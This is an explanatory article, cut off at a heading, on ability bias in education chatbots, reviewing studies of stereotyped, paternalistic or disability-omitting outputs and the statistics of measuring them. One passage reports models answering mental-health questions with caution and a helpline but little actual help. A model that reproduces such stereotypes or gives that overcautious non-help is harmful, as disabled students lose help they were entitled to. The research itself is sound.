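# Ability bias and ableist stereotypes in chatbots used for education

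## What ability bias is and how it reaches the classroom

Ability bias in a chatbot is a systematic difference in how it portrays or treats people according to disability, including leaving disabled people out. It matters in education because students and teachers use general-purpose chatbots to explain lessons, write classroom texts, comment on essays and draft special-education plans. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are built for any use rather than specifically for teaching. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely and well-rated continuations. Many products sold to schools run on the same models. When researchers mention a disability in a request, they often get a different answer, and many of the differences follow stereotypes that long predate computers.

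### Ableism and its stereotypes

Ableism, a wider term than ability bias, covers beliefs and practices that treat disabled people as worth less or capable of less, or that treat the non-disabled body and mind as the norm. *Ability Bias in the Health Professions*, a guide for clinicians from the University of California, San Francisco, describes ability bias as the assumption that able-bodied people are the norm and that disabled people must either strive towards it or keep their distance. This definition suits clinicians because they hold assumptions. It is doubtful that a language model does, and asking it would hardly settle the matter, so research on chatbots looks for differences in what they write.

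An ableist stereotype is a fixed idea about disabled people. The sentences below are invented, but a chatbot could write any of them for a class.

| Stereotype | Invented classroom sentence |
|---|---|
| Dependence | "Maya uses a wheelchair, so a classmate should do the experiment for her." |
| Childishness | "Wow, superstar, a whole paragraph!" (to a 17-year-old with Down syndrome) |
| Inspiration | "Tom is deaf, yet he comes to school every day and reminds us never to give up." |
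| Tragedy | "Then Amir lost his sight, and his dream of becoming a scientist was over." |
| Lesser ability | "Lena has dyslexia, so she can skip the question about the author's argument." |
| Absence | "Everyone in the class ran to the window, saw the parade and heard the band." |

Several of these resemble phrases that UCSF wants clinicians to stop using: "tragic news" about a child, a patient who is "so adorable", a woman "dependent on" public insurance, and "You're so brave". "So adorable" and "You're so brave" are compliments, which is partly why people miss them. It is even harder to notice when disabled children are left out. There is nothing wrong with one story in which every child runs, sees and hears, so only a count over hundreds of stories can show that disabled children are missing.

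Whether an answer counts as biased also depends on how one defines disability. In the medical model, disability is a condition of a person's body or mind that should be treated or compensated for. In the social model, which disabled activists in Britain developed in the 1970s and the sociologist Mike Oliver named in 1983, people have impairments but are disabled by a world built without them in mind, with stairs that have no ramp and worksheets that exist only on paper. UCSF leans towards the social model when it calls disability partly "a failure to accommodate the needs of individuals". Its guide compares two clinicians whose patients have the same impairment. One records a poor ultrasound "due to the patient's inability to get on the exam table". The other asks about the patient's needs when making the appointment, arranges for them, and gets a good scan.

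Critics of the social model, many of them disabled, point out that pain and fatigue remain after a ramp is installed. Schools also cannot simply drop the medical model, because in the United States a child qualifies for special education only after an evaluation finds a disability of a kind listed in the law. Schools therefore use both models, which can lead to opposite judgments of the same chatbot answer. Suppose a student mentions dyslexia and the chatbot shortens the assigned text. Under the medical model, this may look like sensible compensation. Under the social model, the chatbot changed the wrong thing, because the student lacked an audio version of the full text. An accommodation is a change in format, time or method that lets a disabled student reach the same learning goal. Lowered expectations are easier goals or less criticism given because of a label rather than the student's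 work. Deciding where accommodation becomes lowered expectations is as much an ethical question as a technical one.

### How a model comes to express the bias

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies of LLMs in education, explains that developers train an LLM on huge collections of textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. If the people who wrote that text often put "wheelchair" near "confined" and "autism" near "suffers", the model assigns those continuations a higher probability, even if nobody taught it anything about disability.

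Researchers at Pennsylvania State University measured such associations in 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared. According to Penn State's *AI language models show bias against people with disabilities, study finds*, the team took four sentence templates, such as "They are parents of a good person", and replaced the adjective with one of more than 600 terms that describe people with or without disabilities. They ran over 15,000 sentences through each model in this test. Every model rated sentences with disability terms more negatively than sentences without them, and one trained on Twitter posts flipped its rating from positive to negative 86% of the time. The team also gave two text-generating models sentences with a gap to fill, and the models predicted "changed" for "A man has …" and "died" for "A deafblind man has …".

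The models are now very old, which is an advantage here because the experiment shows the associations almost unaltered, before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. However, people don't write to chatbots in such templates.

Before releasing a chatbot, companies pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the answers those raters prefer. They also add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or soften certain content. Raters recognise a slur at once, but they would have more trouble with the sentence about Tom because it is polite and warm, and some would probably prefer it to a plainer one. This training should therefore remove open insults but leave pity, misplaced praise and low expectations largely unchanged. This is an inference from how the training works, and testing it properly would mean comparing the same model before and after.

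*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that subtler bias can persist as models improve. It tested 21 models on questions with and without a mention of disability. Larger models seemed to lose less accuracy than smaller ones when a question mentioned a disability, but they did no better on tone or stereotyping. However, the comparison included few very large models, and all the models tested predate the current generation. Questions about mental health showed smaller gaps than most. Panda and colleagues attribute this partly to content moderation, which makes models answer such questions cautiously, so they make fewer mistakes but also engage less. A student who asks how to revise with an anxiety disorder might get a few sentences of caution and a helpline number, but little help with revising.

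The remaining step happens during the conversation, when the model computes each new word from all the text so far, including the question, any instructions from the company or school, and any facts about the user. Personalisation means fitting the answer to what is known or guessed about the user, and it is often what a disabled student wants. A blind student who asks about a graph needs its shape described in words. But the word "blind" shifts the probabilities of the whole answer, not only the part about the graph. It makes a verbal description more likely, and it may also make an easier follow-up question or a line about courage more likely. Nothing in the basic mechanism separates the need from the stereotype. Newer models that reason at length before they answer could in principle separate the two, if something in their training or instructions prompts them to.

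### How the label reaches the model

All of this requires some signal that a person is disabled. The plainest signal is a disability label, meaning words in the prompt such as "has a learning disability designation".

Students often tell a chatbot about a disability themselves, sometimes as casually as "I have ADHD, can you break this chapter up for me?" Because some chatbots store facts about a user between conversations, a remark made in September can affect the comments on an essay in March. The settings students choose, such as audio narration or transcription, may also hint at a disability without naming one. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a US survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17, found that 44% of those with an Individualized Education Program (IEP) or a 504 plan had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those with neither.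 An IEP is the legally required written plan of goals and services for a student in US special education. A 504 plan typically sets out accommodations for a disabled student outside special education.

School records are another source of disability labels in prompts. Education Week (2025) describes platforms from companies such as Magic School AI and Playground IEP that help staff write IEPs, track data and adapt lessons to a student's goals and accommodations. Teachers can do much the same with an ordinary chatbot by pasting in a paragraph from a student's file. Either way, the student may not know that the label is in the prompt. *Hand in Hand*, a report on the 2024–25 school year by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy non-profit, found that 57% of licensed special-education teachers said they used AI for IEPs or 504 plans, up from 39% a year earlier, though the wording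 of the question changed slightly between the two years.

Finally, the model may infer a disability that nobody has mentioned. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which LLMs linked names, dialects and identity markers with particular traits and occupations. For instance, prompts with male names drew more confident or positive assessments than the same prompts with female names. Spelling errors typical of dyslexia might have a similar effect, as might the English of a Deaf student whose first language is a sign language. Applying these findings to disability is an extrapolation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the other routes. Students would also find this route the hardest to notice or block.

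### The paired-prompt test

Most of the research depends on paired-prompt tests, in which the experimenter sends a model the same request with and without a disability label and compares the answers. Suppose a teacher types "Explain photosynthesis to a 14-year-old", and then, in a fresh conversation, "Explain photosynthesis to a 14-year-old who uses a wheelchair". The wheelchair is irrelevant to the explanation, so if the second answer drops the chemical equation or adds a sentence about perseverance, the label is a likely cause. But chatbots also vary their answers to identical prompts, so a careful tester repeats each prompt many times and compares the two sets of answers.

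AccessEval shows the method on a large scale. Panda and colleagues had an LLM generate everyday questions in six fields, education among them, and checked them by hand. They kept 234 neutral questions and paired each with nine versions, one for each category of disability, which makes 2,106 pairs. They then scored every answer in three ways. A word-list program called VADER rated the tone, a classifier called Regard rated how favourably the text portrayed people, and a second LLM acted as judge of relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For each measure *M* they calculated

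$$\Delta_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(M_{\text{neutral},i} - M_{\text{disability},i} \ge 0.05 \times M_{\text{neutral},i}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of pairs and the bold **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero when it does not. Put simply, Δ is the share of pairs in which the disability version scored at least 5% worse. For education it came to 59% on tone, 51% on portrayal and 34% on quality as the judge rated it.

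These numbers are easy to misread, and Panda and colleagues sometimes do so themselves, as when they describe answers about hearing impairments as over 67% more negative. The figure is the share of pairs in which the answer with the label scored worse, not the size of the drop. It also leaves out how many pairs scored better. If the label made no difference and the scores varied at random, nearly half the pairs could still score worse, so 51% alone proves very little. Panda and colleagues also compared averages, which is better evidence. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, answers to questions about visual impairment were worse on all three measures by more than chance would explain.

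Another difficulty is that the two questions in a pair may call for different answers. One education pair consists of "How can parents support children's education at home?" and the same question about "children with vision impairments". A good answer to the second will probably mention difficulties, and a word-list program may well give it a lower score for doing so. The photosynthesis pair avoids this problem because the right answer is the same for both questions. So does the stricter design in which researchers ask for feedback on identical essays and change only the prompt's description of the writer.

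Panda and colleagues also found that their three measures did not correlate with one another, which is a good reason to distinguish two kinds of harm that writers on bias often conflate. Harm by portrayal occurs when a chatbot spreads a demeaning picture of disabled people. A class that reads ten stories about brave, lonely children in wheelchairs has been harmed in this way, whether or not anyone in the class is disabled. Harm by unequal service occurs when a particular person gets worse help. In AccessEval, one model answered a question about digital textbooks and hearing impairment by suggesting a screen reader, which turns text into speech, and another answer offered captions and sign-language interpreters to people with visual impairments. Such advice can be courteous but useless, while an accurate and complete answer can be full of pity. Some answers do both kinds of harm, such as a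 comment on an essay that admires the student's determination but doesn't mention a flaw in the argument. Rewording the comment could remove the admiration, but the student would still not know about the flaw.

### Use in schools

How much ability bias in chatbots matters depends on how many students and teachers use them. In Common Sense Media's survey from April and May 2026, 70% of US teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and only 14% used purpose-built tutors such as Khanmigo. These figures imply that nearly half of US teenagers use a multi-purpose tool for schoolwork.

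Other surveys give similar figures, and much of the difference between them comes from whom the surveyors asked and how. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) drew on a youth panel run by the research institute RAND. The share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites a figure of four in five US students from Stanford University's AI Index. Use is at least as heavy elsewhere. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 British undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work. In Germany, three quarters of the young people who used AI used it for homework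 or learning, according to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026).

Estimates of AI use among teachers vary. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports from a Gallup poll that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year, while the Center for Democracy & Technology's figure for 2024–25 was 85%. The second survey counted any use in the classroom, which may explain some of the gap. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that teachers' use held steady over the past year. Malek Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report that only 18% of 2,069 US teachers surveyed in early 2026 had any formal guidance from administrators. 58% had no guidance of any kind on using AI for grading and feedback, where a biased answer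 goes straight to a student.

Disabled students are a large group and seem to use chatbots more than their classmates. About 7.5 million US students, nearly 15% of those in public schools, received special-education services in 2022–23, Government Technology reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology compared 394 students who had an IEP or a 504 plan with 632 who had neither. Of the students with plans, 73% had held back-and-forth conversations with AI and half did so at least once a week, compared with 63% and 30% of the others. They were also more likely to worry that an AI tool would treat them unfairly (39% compared with 25%). Some disabled students have no plan, so having one is an imperfect measure of disability, and the survey measured how often students talked to chatbots but not what the chatbots told them.

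## Whom ChatGPT and Gemini describe when asked for a person, a patient or an athlete

Paired-prompt tests add a disability to the request. Most requests don't mention disability, so it also matters whether disabled people appear in the answers at all. In *Disability Ethics and Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Urbina, Vu and Nguyen (2025) asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to describe people and counted how many descriptions mentioned a disability. They wrote for specialists in rehabilitation medicine, but a teacher who asks a chatbot for a character in a maths problem makes much the same request.

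### Three mentions in 120 descriptions

The team, from McGovern Medical School in Houston, had ChatGPT-4 and Gemini describe people, medical patients and athletes. Some prompts asked for someone with a disability and others did not specify. According to *Does ChatGPT Discriminate Against Amputees?*, a report in Amplitude, a magazine for people with limb loss, the two chatbots wrote 120 descriptions in response to the unspecified prompts. Three of them (2.5%) mentioned a disability, while an estimated 15% of people have one. That estimate is close to the World Health Organization figure cited in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) of 1.3 billion people with significant disabilities, or about 16% of humanity.

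If each description had a 15% chance of including a disability, we would expect 18 of the 120 to include one, and three or fewer would do so about six times in a million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the three mentions. The sample is still small, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%, and three mentions are too few to tell which chatbot did worse. If each chatbot wrote half the descriptions, all three mentions would come from the same chatbot about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

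The other 117 descriptions don't mention disability, and this omission counts as bias mainly because of how readers interpret it. Someone who reads about "a 34-year-old teacher who loves cooking" will probably picture a person who walks, sees and hears. If nearly every description omits disability, disabled people seem rarer than they are, and the non-disabled body remains the norm. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* reports on focus groups with 20 disabled people, some of whom felt that AI tools erased or distorted their identities, while others found that the tools affirmed them. A sample of 20 can show that the harm occurs but not how common it is.

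Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, express omission as a number. They gave five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story of up to 100 words about an American student who excels in science class. For each group they then calculated a representation ratio:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = \frac{\text{the group's share of the characters}}{\text{the group's share of the population}}$$

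A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often as expected from its size. Median ratios ranged from 0.22 to 0.66 for racial minorities, and the median for non-binary people was 0.10. Shieh and colleagues did not measure disability, but the same calculation for the 120 descriptions gives 2.5 divided by 15, or 0.17, which looks like severe omission.

However, the two cases differ. Shieh and colleagues inferred race from characters' names and gender mostly from pronouns. A story about a student almost always includes a name and pronouns, but it need not mention the student's hearing.

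### What rate of mention would be fair

A short description leaves out most of what is true of a person, and the 15% benchmark makes sense only if the writer mentions every disability that the people described have. Let *d* be the share of people who have a disability, and *v* the chance that a writer mentions it when describing such a person. The expected rate of mention is then

$$m = d \times v$$

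With *d* at 15%, the result for 120 descriptions depends heavily on *v*.

| Disabilities the writer mentions (*v*) | Expected rate (*m*) | Expected mentions in 120 | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 18 | 0.0006% |
| Half | 7.5% | 9 | 2% |
| A quarter | 3.75% | 4.5 | 34% |
| A sixth | 2.5% | 3 | 65% |

The chatbots' three mentions of disability are far too few if a fair writer would mention half of all disabilities, but unremarkable if a quarter is enough. A hypothetical group of 100 people, 15 of them disabled, suggests that a quarter is more realistic. Three use a wheelchair or a white cane, which a writer mentions four times in five. The other twelve have hearing loss, chronic pain or dyslexia, which a writer mentions one time in ten. The expected total is 2.4 plus 1.2, or 3.6 mentions per 100 descriptions, about a quarter of the 15. These rates are invented but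 plausible, so 15% is too strict a standard for a short description. The count alone doesn't prove that the chatbots left disabled people out more often than a human writer would have.

Giving the same prompts to human writers would provide a useful comparison, but people also leave out disabled characters, so matching them would not make a chatbot fair. The right benchmark also depends on who is being described. Disability is probably more common among patients than in the general population, so 15% is probably too low a benchmark for them. It may be less common among athletes.

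A better test would require the chatbot to state whether each person is disabled. Berger-Estilita, Gisselbaek and colleagues (2025), in *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for tables of 100 people who teach medical simulations or run simulation laboratories, with columns for age, gender, race and medical specialty. The chatbots had to fill in every column for nearly 3,900 profiles, so they could not leave a trait unmentioned. The results varied by chatbot and by role. Men made up about half of Claude's instructors but 63.5% of its laboratory heads. The tables had no column for disability. If one were added, the results could fairly be compared with the share of disabled people in the group concerned.

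Omissions are also easier to judge when the text can be compared with a record. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compares AI summaries of care notes about women and men. Google's Gemma model used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 about men, and "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women. Summaries about women more often mentioned how their "needs" or "ability" were affected, so Gemma may have described some women's disabilities more vaguely rather than omitting them. Checking each summary against its note would show which happened, without any population figure.

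A chatbot could describe disabled people at a fair rate and still cover only a few kinds of disability. For a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, Ertman asked the image generator DALL-E 3 for a "doctor with a disability". It drew one 92% of the time, but 94% of the disabilities were physical and the other 6% were sensory. Dyslexia is hard to draw, but a chatbot can easily write about it. A chatbot that put every seventh person in a wheelchair would come close to the fair rate of 15% while leaving out most disabled people.

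### The words used for disabled people

Urbina and colleagues also analysed the language of the descriptions when the prompt specified a disability. Both chatbots gave disabled people, patients and athletes significantly fewer favourable qualities and more limitations than non-disabled people. "Significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences, but they could still be small.

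The extra limitations are weaker evidence of bias than the missing favourable qualities. An accurate description of a blind runner may well mention that she can't see the track, but blindness doesn't make anyone less funny or determined. Some of the gap in favourable qualities could still come from limited space. Suppose a description has room for ten traits, and eight of them are favourable when the person isn't disabled. If four of a disabled person's ten traits concern the disability, and the same proportion of the other six are favourable, the average falls to 4.8 favourable traits even though the writer's opinion of the person hasn't changed. Counting favourable words only among the traits unrelated to the disability would separate this effect from a lower opinion.

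When disability takes up half of a person's description, it leaves little room for anything else about them, which is a problem in itself. Urbina and colleagues warn that disability "should not be minimized into a singular description or caricature".

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in the study, so its numbers don't describe current chatbots. In the closest later test, Bombieri and colleagues studied wording rather than how often the models mentioned disability. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight model Mixtral write first-person social media posts, either as "a person" or as someone with a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each model wrote 360 posts of each kind.

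Nearly all the posts were cheerful, but when writing as disabled people, all three models used fewer words linked to joy and anticipation and more linked to sadness. Words such as "inclusive", "struggle", "proud" and "victory" were typical of these posts, while "career", "productivity", "festival" and "dinner" were typical of posts written as "a person". This only partly matches the earlier result. The posts included plenty of praise for disabled people, but showed them less often in ordinary life, such as doing the laundry or eating pasta at sunset, and more often facing a challenge, growing and learning acceptance.

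Some of the difference comes from the prompts. One of the six disabled characters had depression, which would lead almost any writer to use sadder words. One of the six tasks asked disabled characters for experiences "related to your disability" and "a person" for experiences "related to your status", and both "related" and "status" are among the words typical of "a person". The word "status" may also have prompted the talk about careers, so the dinners and festivals are firmer evidence.

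Bombieri and colleagues also compared the models' posts with 1,249 Reddit posts by disabled people. About 53% of the real posts were negative, whereas over 96% of the posts each model wrote as a disabled person were positive. People often post on forums when something has gone wrong, so the real posts probably overstate how unhappy their writers are in general. Still, even when writing as someone with depression, GPT-4o-mini never wrote a post that a classifier labelled as depressed.

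Both studies let the model invent the person, so its descriptions may differ because the people do. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing prompts about the same picture. Both prompts ask a model to describe the person in it, but one adds that the person may have a particular disability.

### Practice patients written by a chatbot

Medical students practise on simulated patients, such as actors, mannequins or written cases, before they treat real ones. A teacher can now have a chatbot write forty such patients in an afternoon. If the chatbot mentioned a disability in 2.5% of them, the course would include one disabled patient on average, with a 36% chance of including none. At 15%, it would include six on average, with a 0.15% chance of including none.

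The argument that short descriptions leave out most traits is much weaker for medical cases. A case has to tell students what they need to know to examine and treat the patient, so if it doesn't mention hearing or mobility, they will assume both are normal. But a request for a medical case probably elicits more detail about the patient's body than a request for "a person", so the true rate may well be higher than 2.5%.

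Students whose practice cases include no disabled patients don't learn to arrange an interpreter for a deaf patient with chest pain or to plan for the exam table when a wheelchair user has stomach pain. Doctors already have trouble treating disabled patients well. *Patients with disabilities report feeling disrespect from health care professionals* (I.M. Matters, 2025) describes an analysis of a 2017 US survey in which disabled patients were less likely to say that clinicians treated them with respect, asked their opinions about their care and gave them information that was easy to understand. In *Aspiring to Disability Consciousness in Health Professions Training*, Smeltz, Havercamp and Meeks (2024) write that health professionals hold biases against disabled people and report too little training on disability. They regard competence in treating disabled patients as a minimum and want teachers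 to challenge ableist assumptions as well. Practice cases with hardly any disabled patients would make both goals harder to reach.

Given the second finding, a teacher who notices the gap and asks for "a patient with a disability" will probably get one with more limitations and fewer good qualities. The disability may also become the subject of the case, even when the lesson is about appendicitis. Students would then see disabled people mostly as medical problems and rarely as colleagues. When Ertman asked DALL-E 3 for a disabled doctor with a non-disabled patient, 64% of the images showed a doctor without a disability, and the generator often made the patient disabled instead.

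Urbina and colleagues expect chatbots to become part of healthcare, and they mainly recommend that anyone who uses them in medical systems recognise that they show ability bias and often leave out disabled people. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review of research on ChatGPT, likewise tells teachers to watch for bias in AI-generated teaching material. This advice is sound but hard to follow when a teacher reads the cases one at a time. Urbina and colleagues did not test students, so it is plausible but untested that such cases affect future doctors.

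The shortage of disabled patients is the easier problem to fix, because the teacher can choose the patients instead of leaving that to the chatbot. Before writing any prompts, the teacher can decide that six of the forty patients will be disabled, choose a range of disabilities and pair each with an unrelated illness. The chatbot then writes the cases to match. The teacher still has to check their wording, and should send back a case if its only details about the patient are that she is deaf and has a sore throat.

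## Chatbot stories about disabled children and adults

When a teacher asks a chatbot for a story about a disabled child, the child will almost certainly appear in it, but the portrayal may still be a problem. Such stories take very little effort to produce. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook let parents and teachers make illustrated stories for a particular child, though the research it covers concerned gender. In one of the two main studies of disabled characters, researchers read forty stories themselves, while the other used a language model to judge 25,000.

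### Forty stories read closely

Barron, Collis and colleagues studied forty very short stories that ChatGPT-4 wrote about disabled and neurodivergent children. (Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from what is typical, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia.) The researchers used critical content analysis, which examines who holds power in a text and whose view is taken for granted.

Two checklists guided the reading of the stories. Connor's (2017) lists positive and negative ways of representing disability, and Landrum's (2001) gives criteria for evaluating the elements of a story.

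*Evaluation Rubric* (2023) is a scoring sheet for teachers and school librarians, based partly on an earlier article by Landrum. Its questions include whether the disabled character plays a major role in the plot, whether the disability comes to light naturally as the plot unfolds, and whether the dialogue is genuine. The teacher answers yes, no, unsure or not applicable, notes the passages that support each answer, and adds up the columns. The accompanying guide, *using literature to promote inclusion of people with disabilities*, groups the questions under eight headings, including characterisation, setting, theme and point of view.

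These questions can expose faults that aren't visible in any single word. In an invented story, Leo, who is deaf, sits alone at break. Mia notices him, learns three signs and teaches them to the class. Everyone claps for Mia, and Leo smiles. The story contains no insult and ends happily, but Mia makes every decision and gets the applause, while Leo is only lonely and then grateful.

Barron and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's stories reflected and reinforced society's biases about disability, and discuss both ableism and disableism. Scholars who distinguish the two terms generally use "disableism" for unfair treatment of disabled people and reserve "ableism" for the assumption that a non-disabled body and mind are better. A story depicts disableism if Leo's classmates refuse to let him play, and it relies on ableism if it can end happily only once a device lets him hear.

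Barron and colleagues propose the term disability evasiveness for a process in which non-disabled people claim not to "notice disability". A chatbot might write, "To her friends, Priya wasn't a girl in a wheelchair. She was just Priya." This sounds kind, but friends who didn't notice her wheelchair might arrange to meet at a café she couldn't enter because it had steps. Claiming not to notice disability resembles claiming not to see skin colour, which can make racism harder to discuss.

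The complaints that chatbots evade disability and that they make it the subject of everything are compatible, because a writer can avoid both faults by letting the disability have its ordinary consequences. "Priya took the ramp, got to the door before anyone else and realised she had forgotten her lunch" is about the lunch, but Priya's wheelchair still affects how she gets to the door.

All forty stories were about disabled or neurodivergent children, so they can't show whether ChatGPT-4 wrote better ones about other children. Its stories about other children may have been just as sentimental. Forty stories also give only rough frequencies. If 30 of them shared a fault, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, and a fault that occurs in 5% of stories would have about a 13% chance of not appearing at all. This imprecision matters little for the study's purpose, because Barron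 and colleagues wanted to describe how bias works in a story, and the classroom lessons they suggest need good examples more than exact rates.

### 25,000 stories judged by a model

Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, had five models write about 25,000 short stories. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate*, the stories dealt with common situations such as crossing a street, playing a sport, going to a shop and working at a job. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities, which begin before adulthood and affect both reasoning and everyday skills. The other half were about people with no stated diagnosis, which allowed a comparison that the forty stories lack. A separate instance of an AI model then analysed the stories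 for bias.

Special Olympics, the sports organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, led the study with Oregon State University. The organisation's press release, *Is AI Fair?* (2026), says the main findings held for all five models. It also counters most of the stereotypes with facts about real people.

| Trait | Stories about people with intellectual disabilities, compared with the others | Special Olympics' answer |
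|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | More often had a paternalistic tone, in some cases "over 100 times more likely" | People with intellectual disabilities have jobs, own homes and play sports |
| Dependence | Showed more supervision and less part in decisions | Many live independently and decide without a caregiver |
| Inspiration | More often made the person an inspiration, even for everyday tasks | They already do everyday tasks |
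| Age | Made the person younger, even when no age was given | Its athletes are aged 8 to 80 |
| Exclusion | Showed more hesitation about including the person, sometimes with a negative tone | Such a view could lead to prejudice and exclusion |

In its press release, Special Olympics gives a figure only for paternalism. For the other traits, it reports the direction of the difference but not its size. Chance is unlikely to explain much of the pattern, because with 12,500 stories in each half, it would usually produce a gap of less than 1.3 percentage points. The harder questions are whether the differences are unfair and whether the judge measured them correctly.

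Some difference in support is accurate, because difficulty with everyday skills is part of the definition of an intellectual disability. Renee Manfredi, an athlete leader from Hawaii, accepts this in a response to the study that Special Olympics published: "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that." The differences in age and inspiration are better evidence of bias, because a woman with an intellectual disability is still an adult, and everyday acts such as crossing a street are rarely inspiring.

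The wording of the prompt may also cause some of the gap. A writer asked for a story about "a left-handed man at a shop" will probably work his left-handedness into the plot because the prompt mentions it. The prompts for the comparison stories mentioned no such trait. Adding stories about left-handed people, or people from Norway, would show how much of the effect comes from mentioning any trait and how much is specific to disability.

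OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models, in 2023. Current models may write differently, so the study is better evidence of how models of that generation wrote than of what a chatbot would write for a class today.

### What "over 100 times more likely" can mean

A ratio this large sounds as if nearly every story about a person with an intellectual disability was paternalistic. It need not mean that. If *p*₁ is the share of paternalistic stories with the label and *p*₀ the share without it, the ratio is

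$$R = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

and it becomes enormous when *p*₀ is close to zero. The figures below are invented. They suppose that one model wrote 2,500 stories of each kind.

| Paternalistic without the label | Paternalistic with the label | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.04%) | 105 (4.2%) | 105 | 4.2 points |
| 20 (0.8%) | 2,100 (84%) | 105 | 83.2 points |
| 1,000 (40%) | 2,000 (80%) | 2 | 40 points |

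The ratio is 105 both when 4.2% of the labelled stories are paternalistic and when 84% are. The difference would matter a lot to a teacher, because a class that read 25 stories would meet about one paternalistic story at the lower rate and 21 at the higher. Even when the ratio is only 2, the label adds far more paternalistic stories than in the top row. The ratio in the top row is also fragile, because one more paternalistic story among the unlabelled stories would cut it from 105 to about 53.

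If "more likely" compares shares, the rate without the label must have been below 1%, since no share can exceed 100%. But researchers often report odds ratios, which others then describe as "times more likely". The odds are the share of stories with a trait divided by the share without it, so

$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A rise from 10% to 92% gives an odds ratio of about 104, although the share has risen only ninefold. "Over 100 times" could therefore describe a rare fault that is still rare after a slight increase, or a common fault that has become nearly universal.

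The words "in some cases" also matter. If a team compares five models on six traits, it gets thirty ratios, and the largest will usually be well above the typical one. It will probably also overstate the true ratio, since chance partly determines which ratio is largest. This does not cast doubt on the direction of the finding. Paternalism towards an adult with no diagnosis is probably rare in any story, so a high ratio is plausible, but the two percentages behind it would be much more useful.

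### A model as judge

Coffey and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge the 25,000 stories because a person spending two minutes on each would need more than 800 hours. GPT-4-Turbo had also written some of the stories. The judging instance had no record of writing them, but it had the same training and therefore the same associations.

A model that judges its own stories may miss bias in them. For example, if GPT-4-Turbo treats it as normal for a sister to choose a 40-year-old man's clothes when he has an intellectual disability, it may write that scene and later fail to mark it as paternalistic, which would make the measured gap too small. The words "intellectual disability" could just as well lead a judge to label ordinary kindness as paternalism, which would make the gap too large.

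The size of the second error is easy to underestimate. If *p* is the true share of paternalistic stories, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of the remaining stories that it marks wrongly, the measured share is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that 10% of the stories are paternalistic, both with and without the label, and that the judge detects 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly marks 1% of the other stories as paternalistic when there is no label, but 20% when there is one. The measured shares are then 9.9% and 27%, so paternalism appears nearly three times as common in the labeled stories even though the true rates are equal. When the trait is rare, even small errors can create a large apparent difference. A judge with false-alarm rates of 0.04% and 4.2% would produce the ratio of 105 in the top row of the table from 5,000 stories that contained no paternalistic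 sentences.

Research on automated judges is mixed. In *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023), Penn State researchers warn that commercial tools for rating the tone of a text are often biased against disabled people. A judge with the same bias would give a story a worse score merely because it mentions a disability. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), however, compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with those of trained annotators from the disability community, and found that disabled participants agreed equally with both but preferred the model's. This is encouraging, though spotting ableist language is a different task from judging whether a whole story is paternalistic.

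*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs chose items described in LLM-written prose more often than people did. Any such preference should largely cancel out when the two halves are compared, because a model wrote every story in both. It could still distort a ranking of the five models, because the judge might score stories in its own style more leniently.

To measure how much the label affects the judge's scores, researchers could take a few hundred stories about people with no diagnosis, insert "who has an intellectual disability" after the character's name, and have the judge score both versions. Any change in the score would come from the label, since nothing else in the story has changed. People with intellectual disabilities could also score a sample, to see whether the judge's scores match theirs. The judge's scores for age need less checking than its scores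 for tone, at least when a story states the character's age.

### Posts that are too cheerful

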